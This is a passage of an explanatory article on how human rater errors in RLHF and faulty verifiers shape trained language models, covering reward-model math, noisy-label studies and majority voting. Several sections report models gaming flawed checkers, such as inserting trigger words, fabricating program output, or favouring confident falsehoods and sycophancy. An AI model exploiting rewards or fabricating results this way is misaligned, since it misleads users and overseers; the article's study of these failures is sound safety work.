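# Asymmetric Costs of Errors in Human Feedback for AI Safety

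## How human ratings train a model, and the ways a rating can be wrong

Companies train AI chatbots partly on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers. A rater picks the better of two answers to the same question or scores a single answer, and training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer that raters liked. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some raters are paid contractors and others are ordinary users clicking a thumbs-up, and both groups get some ratings wrong.

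In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a question whose answers are easy to rate wrongly. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply with a date only if it knew. Three tries produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

No rater took part in that exercise, but suppose one had. The model writes two answers, "3 July" and "I'm not sure", and a rater who has never heard of Kalai has to choose between them. The first answer is short and does what the user asked, but checking it would take a while. The rater has a few hundred more pairs to get through, so they pick "3 July" without checking it.

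Raters do sometimes get such pairs right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to chatbots. Someone had asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had resigned in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. Since raters will still make some mistakes, the important questions for the safety of the finished model are whether some wrong ratings do much more damage than others and, if so, how the people who collect ratings should change their methods.

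### From a click to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; still under revision in September 2026) splits RLHF into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and use them to train a separate reward model, which predicts how a rater would judge an answer. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In this last step, researchers call the language model the policy because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers.

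The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, the reward *r*. To connect that number to the raters' clicks, developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that the rater picks A. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded clicks as closely as possible. For a single pair that many raters have judged, the best-fitting gap in reward equals the logarithm of the odds. If 60 raters out of 100 pick "3 July" over "I'm not sure", the reward for the false date ends up higher than the reward for the honest answer by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

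The last step then maximises

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and τ sets how heavily to penalise it. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from where it started and exploit the reward model's weaknesses without improving.

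The exact solution to this objective is a policy that multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(*r*/τ) and rescales the results to add up to one. In the birthday example, suppose the starting model writes "3 July" and "I'm not sure" equally often, and the gap in reward is 0.41, as before. With τ = 1, the trained policy gives the false date 1.5 times as often as the honest answer, exactly matching the raters' 60–40 split. With τ = 0.1, the ratio rises to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The policy then gives the false date 98% of the time, although 40% of the raters had chosen the honest answer.

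Real training only approximates this ideal, and a real reward model has to generalise across thousands of different questions, so nobody should read the 98% as a forecast. The amplification is real, though. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same point in general terms: errors that look minor in the reward model can grow large once a policy optimises against it. (Readers who follow up the mathematics should watch the symbol β. In that paper a larger β means more drift from the starting model, while in Lambert's book it means less.)

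Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection favours answers with high reward. A smaller τ increases this pressure. Best-of-N selection applies it without further training. The model writes N answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. As N grows, the result depends more on the reward model's scores, including any errors in them.

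Some developers skip the separate reward model. The best-known way to do this, direct preference optimisation, updates the policy directly from the recorded choices. It is derived from the same objective and the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it also learns from wrong choices.

### Where human ratings enter in 2026

Human raters supply a smaller part of the training signal than they did when ChatGPT came out. For mathematics and code, developers often use a verifier, an automatic checker such as a set of unit tests. For many other tasks, they use another language model as a judge. Lambert reports that machine-written text has largely replaced human writing as a source of example answers for models to imitate. Academic experiments find that AI preference judgements work about as well as human ones, but the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders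 do not know in what proportion the labs use the two.

Some pipelines send most comparisons to an AI judge and only the hard ones to people. This saves money, but it also means that humans increasingly rate the items they are most likely to get wrong.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) lists four places where human data enters: examples for fine-tuning, preference data, data to train and align AI judges, and labels for measuring quality. A rater's mistake in ordinary preference data affects one comparison among many thousands. If developers use the same rater's labels to build or check an AI judge, and the judge learns the mistake, it will repeat it in every verdict, and it can give far more verdicts than human raters could. Replacing raters with a judge therefore doesn't remove rater error, and may make it harder to see.

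### Two ways to sort the errors

A rater can err by judging a bad answer good, which is a false approval, or by judging a good answer bad, which is a false rejection. Research papers usually call these false positives and false negatives.

The other way is by pattern. A random error is a mistake whose chance doesn't depend on the features of the question or answer, once the answer's true quality is given. A systematic error recurs whenever a question or answer has a certain feature, so a model can learn to trigger it or avoid it. Crossing the two gives four kinds of mistake, shown here for raters who check dates of birth:

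| | False approval | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| **Random error** | A tired rater hits the wrong key and passes a wrong date | The same slip fails a correct date |
| **Systematic error** | Raters pass wrong dates whenever the answer sounds certain | Raters fail "I'm not sure" whenever they see it, even when the model has no way of knowing |

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point to boredom, time pressure and pay per item, which rewards cutting corners, as causes of random errors. A common way to model these errors is to multiply the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number for each rater's reliability. At zero, the rater chooses at random, with even odds. At any positive value, the better answer wins more than half the time, and it wins more often as the value rises. The model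 can therefore describe a careless rater, but not a careful one who is misled by confidently stated dates.

Casper and colleagues also describe mistakes that many raters share. Raters looking for text that breaks no rules may come to prefer evasive answers with little content. Models that sound confident but are wrong can also get more favourable ratings, and later experiments have measured this second bias directly. Hiring more raters of the same kind doesn't help with either bias.

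Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that disagreement between raters is mostly random rather than systematic when everyone understands the criterion in the same way, holds a stable view, and can record it accurately in the interface. Many simple quality comparisons plausibly meet those conditions, but judgements about harm or political neutrality often don't. When the researchers dropped the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had only been adding evenly spread noise, the averages should have barely changed.

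This partly conflicts with a rule of thumb in Lambert's book, that human data is noisy but has low bias, while AI feedback has little noise but high bias. The rule may well hold as a comparison between the two sources, but it seems to understate how biased human ratings are in themselves. Lambert's own chapter on preference data lists several biases common enough to pass into finished models.

Systematic errors tend to involve hedges, abstentions, calibration and sycophancy. A hedge is wording that signals uncertainty, such as "I think" or "perhaps". An abstention is a refusal to answer because the model doesn't know. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false, as when a user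 writes "Kalai was born in March, wasn't he?" and the model says yes.

### One click, two possible mistakes

The rater who picked "3 July" over "I'm not sure" may have falsely approved the wrong date or falsely rejected the honest answer. One rater might make that choice because they trust the date too much, and another because they doubt the date but think "I'm not sure" is useless. The dataset records both choices the same way, as a preference for A over B.

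Overrating the false date and underrating the honest answer are also equivalent in the formula, because it contains only the difference *r*(A) − *r*(B). Raising the reward of the false date by one point has the same effect on the predicted click as lowering the reward of the honest answer by one point. Liu and colleagues make this point in statistical terms, saying that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. Within a single comparison, then, the two errors are the same wrong click, and it makes no sense to ask which was worse.

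If raters score each answer separately, an auditor can tell false approvals from false rejections. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for grading honesty from 1 to 5. A confident answer that is entirely wrong gets 1, the same answer with a hedge gets 2, and "I don't know" gets 3. On that scale, a rater who gives the confident wrong answer "3 July" a 4 has overrated it by three points, which is a false approval. A rater who gives "I'm not sure" a 1 has underrated an honest answer by two points, which is a false rejection.

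Looking up the real birthday and adding it as a third answer also helps distinguish the two errors. The correct ranking puts the real date first, "I'm not sure" second and the false date last. If raters treat the false date as equal to the true one, they have overrated the falsehood. If they rate the false date far below the true one but put "I'm not sure" lower still, they have underrated abstention.

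One reason developers still use pairwise data is that it cancels out differences in how harshly raters score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed scores that 15 raters had given to summaries of news articles, and found that several were consistently severe and several consistently lenient. After they corrected for this, and for some raters' habit of sticking to the middle of the scale, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of every other system and of the summaries written by people. In a pairwise comparison, a uniformly harsh rater does no harm, because taking a point off both answers doesn't change which one is preferred. But because the comparison records only that preference, a wrong choice doesn't show whether the rater overrated one answer or underrated the other.

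Even when developers collect richer ratings, they often discard the extra detail before training. Lambert notes that some early projects let raters say how strongly they preferred an answer, on an eight-point scale, and then kept only which answer they preferred. Meta used the strength of preference in reward training for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3, because the benefit had shrunk as the models grew.

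### Adding up the cost

With the error types separated, their total cost is a simple sum:

total cost = Σ (frequency of each error type × cost of one error of that type)

Accuracy doesn't measure how much harm a rater's errors do. Two raters who each judge 1,000 answers and get 900 right are both 90% accurate, but the first might make 90 false rejections and 10 false approvals, while the second makes 10 false rejections and 90 false approvals. If a false approval does ten units of harm and a false rejection does one, the first rater's errors do 190 units of harm and the second's do 910. These weights are only for illustration, and setting realistic ones is a separate problem.

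Published test results for models show the same effect. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But if each abstention carries a penalty of 1 and each wrong answer a penalty of *c*, then o4-mini's total penalty per hundred questions is 75*c* + 1, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's is 26*c* + 52. These are equal when *c* is about 1.04, so anyone who thinks a wrong answer is at least 5% worse than no answer should prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini, despite its lower accuracy.

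Standard metrics for reward models can miss bad ratings as well. In psychology, *choice blindness* is the failure to notice that someone has switched the option you chose. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested raters for it and found that they did not notice when their preferences were swapped, and that reward models learned from the resulting bad labels with no visible change in the usual evaluation scores.

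The cost in the formula also has to be the cost after training, which may be very different from the harm done by the original click. One rater approving one wrong birthday has almost no effect, but if a modest majority of raters habitually approve wrong dates and the optimisation pressure is high, the trained policy may state false dates to everyone who asks. Estimating an error's cost therefore requires both of its labels, pattern and direction.

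## Random mistakes and systematic ones

Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and 80% of attentive raters would say so. If one click in five lands on the wrong button, whichever answer the rater meant to pick, A will win 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the comparisons, and the other 32% of the labels will favour the worse answer. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these labels gives a reward gap of ln(68/32), or 0.75, compared with ln(80/20), or 1.39, without the misclicks. The misclicks shrink the gap by almost half, but A still gets the higher reward.

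The general rule, if a fraction ε of clicks flip at random, is

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2ε) × (true share − ½)

As long as ε is below one half, the factor in front is positive, so random flips can't reverse a preference. They do make it harder to measure, and in this example developers would need nearly four times as many labels to estimate the smaller margin with the same relative precision. But no user would notice the effect on the trained policy. With τ = 0.1 and a starting model that writes A and B equally often, the policy ends up writing A about 1,900 times as often as B, compared with about a million times as often with clean labels.

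### When the mistakes cluster

Other raters might be careful on most prompts but bad at one kind. They might pick the worse answer 60% of the time on a tenth of the prompts, perhaps those that pair a confident falsehood with an honest "I'm not sure", and 5% of the time on the rest. Then 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5% of their labels would be wrong, about a third of the error rate in the first dataset.

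This dataset is much more accurate overall. But on the special tenth of prompts, the fitted reward gap is ln(40/60), or −0.41, so the worse answer gets the higher reward. Training at τ = 0.1 produces the worse answer 98% of the time on those prompts, as it did with the false birthday.

Collecting more labels of the same kind makes this worse. With random flips, a larger sample brings the observed share closer to 68%, which is well above one half. On the special tenth, it brings the share closer to 40%, so a small sample might give the right order by luck, but a large one will almost always give the wrong order.

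Developers often test a reward model on ratings that they held back from training, but this doesn't catch the bias either, because those ratings contain the same mistakes. A reward model that has learned the raters' bias does better on this test than one that always scores the better answer higher, matching 91.5% of the held-back ratings compared with 89.5%.

A systematic error reverses the reward model's preference only if the model can tell the special prompts from the others. If it can't, it learns one average preference, which is 89.5% correct, and gets the order right everywhere. A more capable reward model may therefore do worse here than a crude one. Raters also have to be wrong more than half the time on the special prompts. Below that rate, a systematic error shrinks the gap, as a random error would.

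Statisticians call errors whose rate varies from item to item instance-dependent noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an item has probability ρ of being labeled wrongly, its expected training loss is a weighted sum, with weight 1 − ρ on the loss against the true label and weight ρ on the loss against wrong labels. On items where ρ is high, wrong labels dominate the training signal, even if the average error rate is low.

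In this example, a feature of the question misleads the raters, so the damage is limited to a tenth of the prompts. If a feature of the answer misleads them, such as a confident tone, the policy can add it to answers on any subject. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

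### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Random error is easy to test, because an experimenter can swap winners and losers at random in a preference dataset. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) did this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, using four public datasets and reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. They report that performance held up until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. That is a little generous, since at 30% the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. But their decline fits the formula. As the share of flips rose, the predicted probabilities gathered around 50% and did not reverse. On one dataset, the reward model's calibration improved, presumably because it had been overconfident.

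How much noise do real datasets contain? Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong, on five public datasets:

| Dataset | Who rated | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

If the flagged labels in SHP, which compares pairs of Reddit replies, were all random flips, less than 5% of the true margin would remain. For HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, 22% would remain. Shen and colleagues also suspected that HH-RLHF was already noisy, because the predictions of models trained on it moved towards 50% especially quickly when they added flips. They also found that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair tend to be very similar, so many of the flagged labels may be close calls, where neither choice is much of a mistake.

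The low figures are less trustworthy than the high ones. This kind of program flags labels that don't fit the pattern in the rest of the data, so it can miss a mistake that raters make consistently, because that mistake is part of the pattern. On the tenth of prompts described above, it would tend to flag the 40% of labels that were right. A figure of 1.4% is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is free of systematic error.

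### Youden's J and the switch at zero

A verifier usually passes or fails one answer at a time, so its rates of false approval and false rejection can differ. Youden's J, which dates from 1950, combines them:

J = (share of good answers that pass) − (share of bad answers that pass)

J equals 1 minus the false rejection rate minus the false approval rate. Unit tests that pass 90% of correct programs and 20% of faulty ones have a J of 0.7. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. A negative J means bad answers pass more often than good ones. If a rater flips 20% of verdicts on both good and bad answers, J is 0.6, the same factor that shrank the margin in the first example.

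Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does to training. They studied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training favours those that score above the group's average. Subtracting the average cancels any leniency that applies to good and bad answers alike. What remains, on average, is an advantage of J/σ for good answers over bad ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. In the simplest case, the share *p* of bad answers then changes at the rate

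d*p*/d*t* = −η × (J/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

with η the learning rate. Everything on the right apart from J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above zero, bad answers die out, and below zero they take over. At exactly zero the model drifts.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and corrupted the unit-test verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

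| J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 14.6% or 16.0%, depending on the mix of errors |
| 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 20.8% |

The switch is abrupt and occurs where the theory predicts. Rad and colleagues caution that as the model got worse, it may have written answers that exceeded the length limit. Their software scored such answers as zero, which would have lowered the real J further.

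They also argue that any positive J leads to the same final accuracy and that noise only delays it. Their experiments can't settle this, because they stopped after 1,410 training steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. Under their theory, the result changes once training includes the Kullback–Leibler penalty that RLHF normally uses. The policy then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower positive J leaves it with more bad answers. (The penalty also prevents total collapse when J is negative.) In RLHF, random rater error should therefore lower final quality as well as slow training.

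J has the same weakness as accuracy when it is computed over a whole dataset. If the raters with the special tenth of prompts err equally often in both directions, their J is 0.9 on ordinary prompts and −0.2 on the special ones. Their overall J is 0.79, which looks good.

### How much noise training can take

The most quoted evidence for tolerance comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for some questions, so that every wrong answer to those questions earned a point and every right answer earned nothing. With 40% of questions flipped, the model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% flipped, where J reaches zero, training failed.

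The model Lv and colleagues trained could learn even though 40% of its questions taught it the opposite of the truth. The researchers chose the flipped questions at random, so no feature set them apart, and what the model learned from the other 60% carried over to them. If the flipped 40% had all been geometry problems, the model could have learned to get geometry wrong.

Llama-3.1-8B did much worse in the same study. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's stronger reasoning before training, and another of their experiments supports this. They rewarded Qwen for using phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking its answers, and it still peaked at 70.21%.

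If a reward that ignores correctness works nearly as well as a correct one, the 72.02% mostly reflects what Qwen already knew. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) observes that the gains from noisy and random rewards on Qwen2.5 don't carry over to Llama or OLMo, another open model. Qwen may also have seen the test problems during training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a sibling model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) disputes that contamination is the main cause and argues that a model's tolerance for noisy rewards depends on how well it already fits the task. Either explanation gives reason to doubt that 40% noise is safe for a model learning something new.

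Lv and colleagues' tests on open-ended questions are closer to ordinary RLHF. They trained reward models on human helpfulness ratings, stopped the training at different points, and used the resulting reward models to train Qwen-2.5-7B. Training with a reward model that was 85% accurate gave a net win rate only 4 percentage points better than training with one that was 75% accurate, but 25 points better than training with one that was 65% accurate.

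Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that random flips are a poor imitation of real mistakes. They built an answer key from wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced. An earlier team had used the same material as "100% wrong" labels, but Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of the labels were correct and removed them. The model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 8 to 10 points below the same model trained on a clean key. Its average reward during training was far higher than with the clean key, because the false key matched answers it already tended to produce.

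*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar experiment that used each model's most frequent wrong answer as the label. Qwen models still generalised when almost all the labels were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did poorly on new problems, which suggests that they had learned the wrong answers. The two papers are compatible, since Zhu and Kang's model also did better than before training when allowed one attempt per problem, though it improved much less than it would have with correct labels.

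Zhu and Kang also tested real human mistakes. They checked 600 items from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain questions into database queries, and found errors in 372. Across five models, training on the original items gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. This is the most realistic of these experiments, but without a comparison run using the same number of random flips, it can't show how much of the damage came from the errors' pattern. The wider evidence also relies heavily on one model family. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model.

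### A shift that does little harm

One experiment seems to contradict the whole argument. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on ratings that record how strongly a rater prefers one answer, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They then corrupted the ratings in two ways. "Systematic shift" moved a rating one step up or down, and "random noise" replaced it with any value on the scale. These are the resulting average scores on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models rank answers correctly:

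| Share of ratings corrupted | One-step shift | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

The shift did almost no harm even when it affected every rating, while random replacement eventually made the reward model no better than guessing. Small differences in the table mean little, because the score under shift dropped at 75% and recovered at 100%. But the gap between the two kinds of error in the lower rows is too large to dismiss.

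However, the label "systematic" is misleading. Each shift was equally likely to go up or down and did not depend on the content of the answers, so in the terms used here it was a random error of limited size. The shifts also never reversed a stated preference, whereas random replacement often does. One step can turn a slight preference for A into a tie or a stronger preference for A, but not into a preference for B.

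The experiment shows that a systematic error does harm by changing the order of answers. On the honesty scale, a confident false date gets 1 and "I don't know" gets 3. If a rater's systematic bias adds one point to every confident answer, the false date gets 2 and still ranks below "I don't know". If the bias adds three points, the false date gets 4 and ranks above it.

### Why a majority vote doesn't help

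The standard remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority verdict. It works when most raters would get the item right. Applied to the two examples, and assuming that raters vote independently, it gives these chances of a correct verdict:

| Number of raters | Random flips (each 68% right) | Special tenth (each 40% right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 40% |
| 11 | 90% | 25% |
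| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

Majority voting strengthens whatever leaning the raters already share. If a company hires 101 raters who each tend to believe a wrong date when it is stated confidently, their majority vote will be wrong more often than a single rater's verdict.

Raters may also make the same mistakes because they share instructions, time limits and gaps in knowledge. Shared mistakes weaken a vote even where most raters are right. Under a standard formula, *n* votes with an average correlation of *c* carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the votes of nine leading AI judges gave about as much information as two independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones. The correlation among human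 raters may be different.

Asking one model the same question many times and taking the majority answer has the same problem. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and on 73% of questions from AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition.

Companies often judge their raters by how often they agree with each other, but this measure also misses shared errors. Shen and colleagues quote an agreement rate of 73% from early work on training models to follow instructions. If two raters erred independently and equally often, that rate would imply that each was wrong about 16% of the time. But if both raters trust any date that is stated confidently, they will agree on every false one, which raises their agreement rate. Finding a mistake that all the raters share requires comparing their verdicts with an answer already known to be right.

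## Approving a bad answer and rejecting a good one

A mistake that all the raters share can be a false approval or a false rejection. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an early argument that false approvals do more damage. They trained agents to follow written instructions in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, using rewards from a model that compares images with text. Such a model may reward half-finished work. If the instruction is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, the agent may earn a reward just for picking up the tool.

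When Huang and colleagues simulated false approvals and false rejections separately, false approvals lowered the agents' final scores more. Their theoretical argument is weaker than this experiment because it shows only that false approvals raise an upper limit on how much performance an agent can lose, and the actual loss may not rise with that limit.

The usual explanation is that a model can seek out an answer that earns a reward by mistake, but can often avoid one that earns a punishment by mistake. The formula for the trained policy, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(*r*/τ), gives the same result. Take a question with 100 possible answers, all equally likely at the start. Fifty are good and have a reward of 1, fifty are bad and have a reward of 0, and τ is 0.25. Now change the reward of a single answer by two points:

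| Error | Good answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 98.2% |
| One bad answer gets 2 instead of 0 | 47.4% |
| One good answer gets −1 instead of 1 | 98.2% |

The one overrated answer makes up more than half of the model's output. The underrated answer disappears, but users lose almost nothing because the other 49 good answers take its place.

This depends on other answers also being good. If only one of the 100 answers is good, the policy gives it 35.5% of the time when the rewards are correct, and 0.02% of the time when a false rejection lowers its reward by two points.

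### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the claim directly. Their task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a computer can always work out the right answer, they could track both the reward the model received and the reward it deserved. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps each, and planted one error at a time in an otherwise perfect checker. These are the percentages of new problems that each model then solved on a single attempt:

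| What the checker did wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejected half of all right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Approved half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejected right answers that used a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejected right answers that lacked the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Approved wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
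| Approved any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Approved any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, under the same sampling settings, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%.

Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected answers with the formula marker, the models stopped using the marker and then learned the arithmetic as usual. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that rejected every answer in English, so almost nothing earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words until the language detector no longer classified them as English. Both models then improved at the task.

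Systematic false approvals did lasting damage. With the checker that accepted near misses, accuracy rose for a while and then levelled off. By about step 50, the checker was approving nearly every wrong answer, and training can't favor correct answers when every answer to a question earns the same reward.

When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model put it at the front of its answer and usually did the sum correctly. When the trigger word was "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and made up the program's output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it reported −33.054.

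The same three outcomes (delay, plateau and collapse) appeared with other random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But OLMo3-7B doesn't fully fit the rule that false rejections only cause delay. It lost 13.5 points with random false rejections, more than the 6.1 it lost with random false approvals. It also lost 8.9 points when the checker rejected answers without the formula marker. More training might have closed these gaps, but the experiment stopped at 500 steps.

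### Why "python" was worse than "Certainly"

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*. For each answer, they take its true reward, subtract the average true reward of the answers to the same question, and divide by the standard deviation. The conditional advantage is the mean of this number over all answers that contain the trigger.

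Suppose a model writes four answers to a question and only one is right. The right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. A trigger word's conditional advantage is the average score of the answers that contain it. If "Certainly" appears in the right answer and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is 0.58. If "python" appears in two wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58. Answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others when this value is positive and worse when it is negative.

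They then repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases as triggers. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage caused plateaus. Rewarding "to the result" encouraged the model to describe each addition in those words, which it could do while still getting the sum right. Rewarding "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt's instructions, led the model to collapse into repeating the prompt over and over.

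"Let me verify" also tended to appear in worse answers, but it did almost no harm. It was rarer at the start, so the rewards for correct arithmetic removed it before the false approvals could make it more common. The experiment covered only phrases that started out in 5% to 15% of answers, so "rare" here means about 5%.

A trigger's effect also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error had no effect on it. But it collapsed under nearly every version of the near-miss error, where the other two models had only levelled off. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to train it to produce fully correct ones.

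Another test made the triggers work only some of the time, which is closer to how human raters behave. When the checker approved 80% of the wrong answers containing "python", training slowed badly but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the trigger had almost no effect, probably because a wrong answer containing it earned 0.5 on average and the model soon earned more than that by doing the arithmetic honestly. An exploit spreads only if it earns more than the honest answers the model can find.

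The near-miss checker's error rate also could not have predicted how well the trained models would do. The original version accepted answers on both sides of the correct one. When Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely above or below the correct answer, the checker made fewer false approvals at the start of training, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo.

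A one-sided range may push the model to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the right answer is 80 and the checker accepts anything from 72 to 88. A model that is unsure of its arithmetic does best by aiming for the middle of the range, which is the right answer. If the checker accepts only 80 to 88, the safest target is 84. The wider range accepts more wrong answers, but the errors above and below 80 cancel out.

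### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out mathematically when a wrong reward matters. A policy gives each answer an internal score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. In the simplest version of their model, training changes an answer's logit at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the current average reward)

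Training therefore raises the probability of an answer with an above-average reward quickly if the model already writes it often, but slowly if the model rarely writes it, even when the answer is excellent.

In the main example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all other answers have −1. Suppose the model initially writes the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, with the other 79% spread thinly over many bad answers. The average reward is −0.62. The best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016, and the mediocre answer's grows at 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284, more than 17 times as fast.

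The model comes to give the mediocre answer almost every time, and the best answer becomes even rarer than it was at the start. The average reward is then close to 0.8 and there is little variation left to learn from, so training stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that the stall can last arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. But if a rater wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves straight to the best answer, so training is faster than it would have been with correct rewards.

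They sort reward errors into three groups:

| Effect | Error | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad answer gets a high reward | Its reward is higher than the best answer's |
| Harmful | A bad answer gets a middling reward | Its reward is above the starting average but below the best answer's, and the model starts out writing it more often than the best answer |
| Benign | An answer gets a wrong reward that is still low | Its reward is below the starting average, and it isn't the best answer |
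| Benign | An answer gets any wrong reward | The model almost never writes it at the start |
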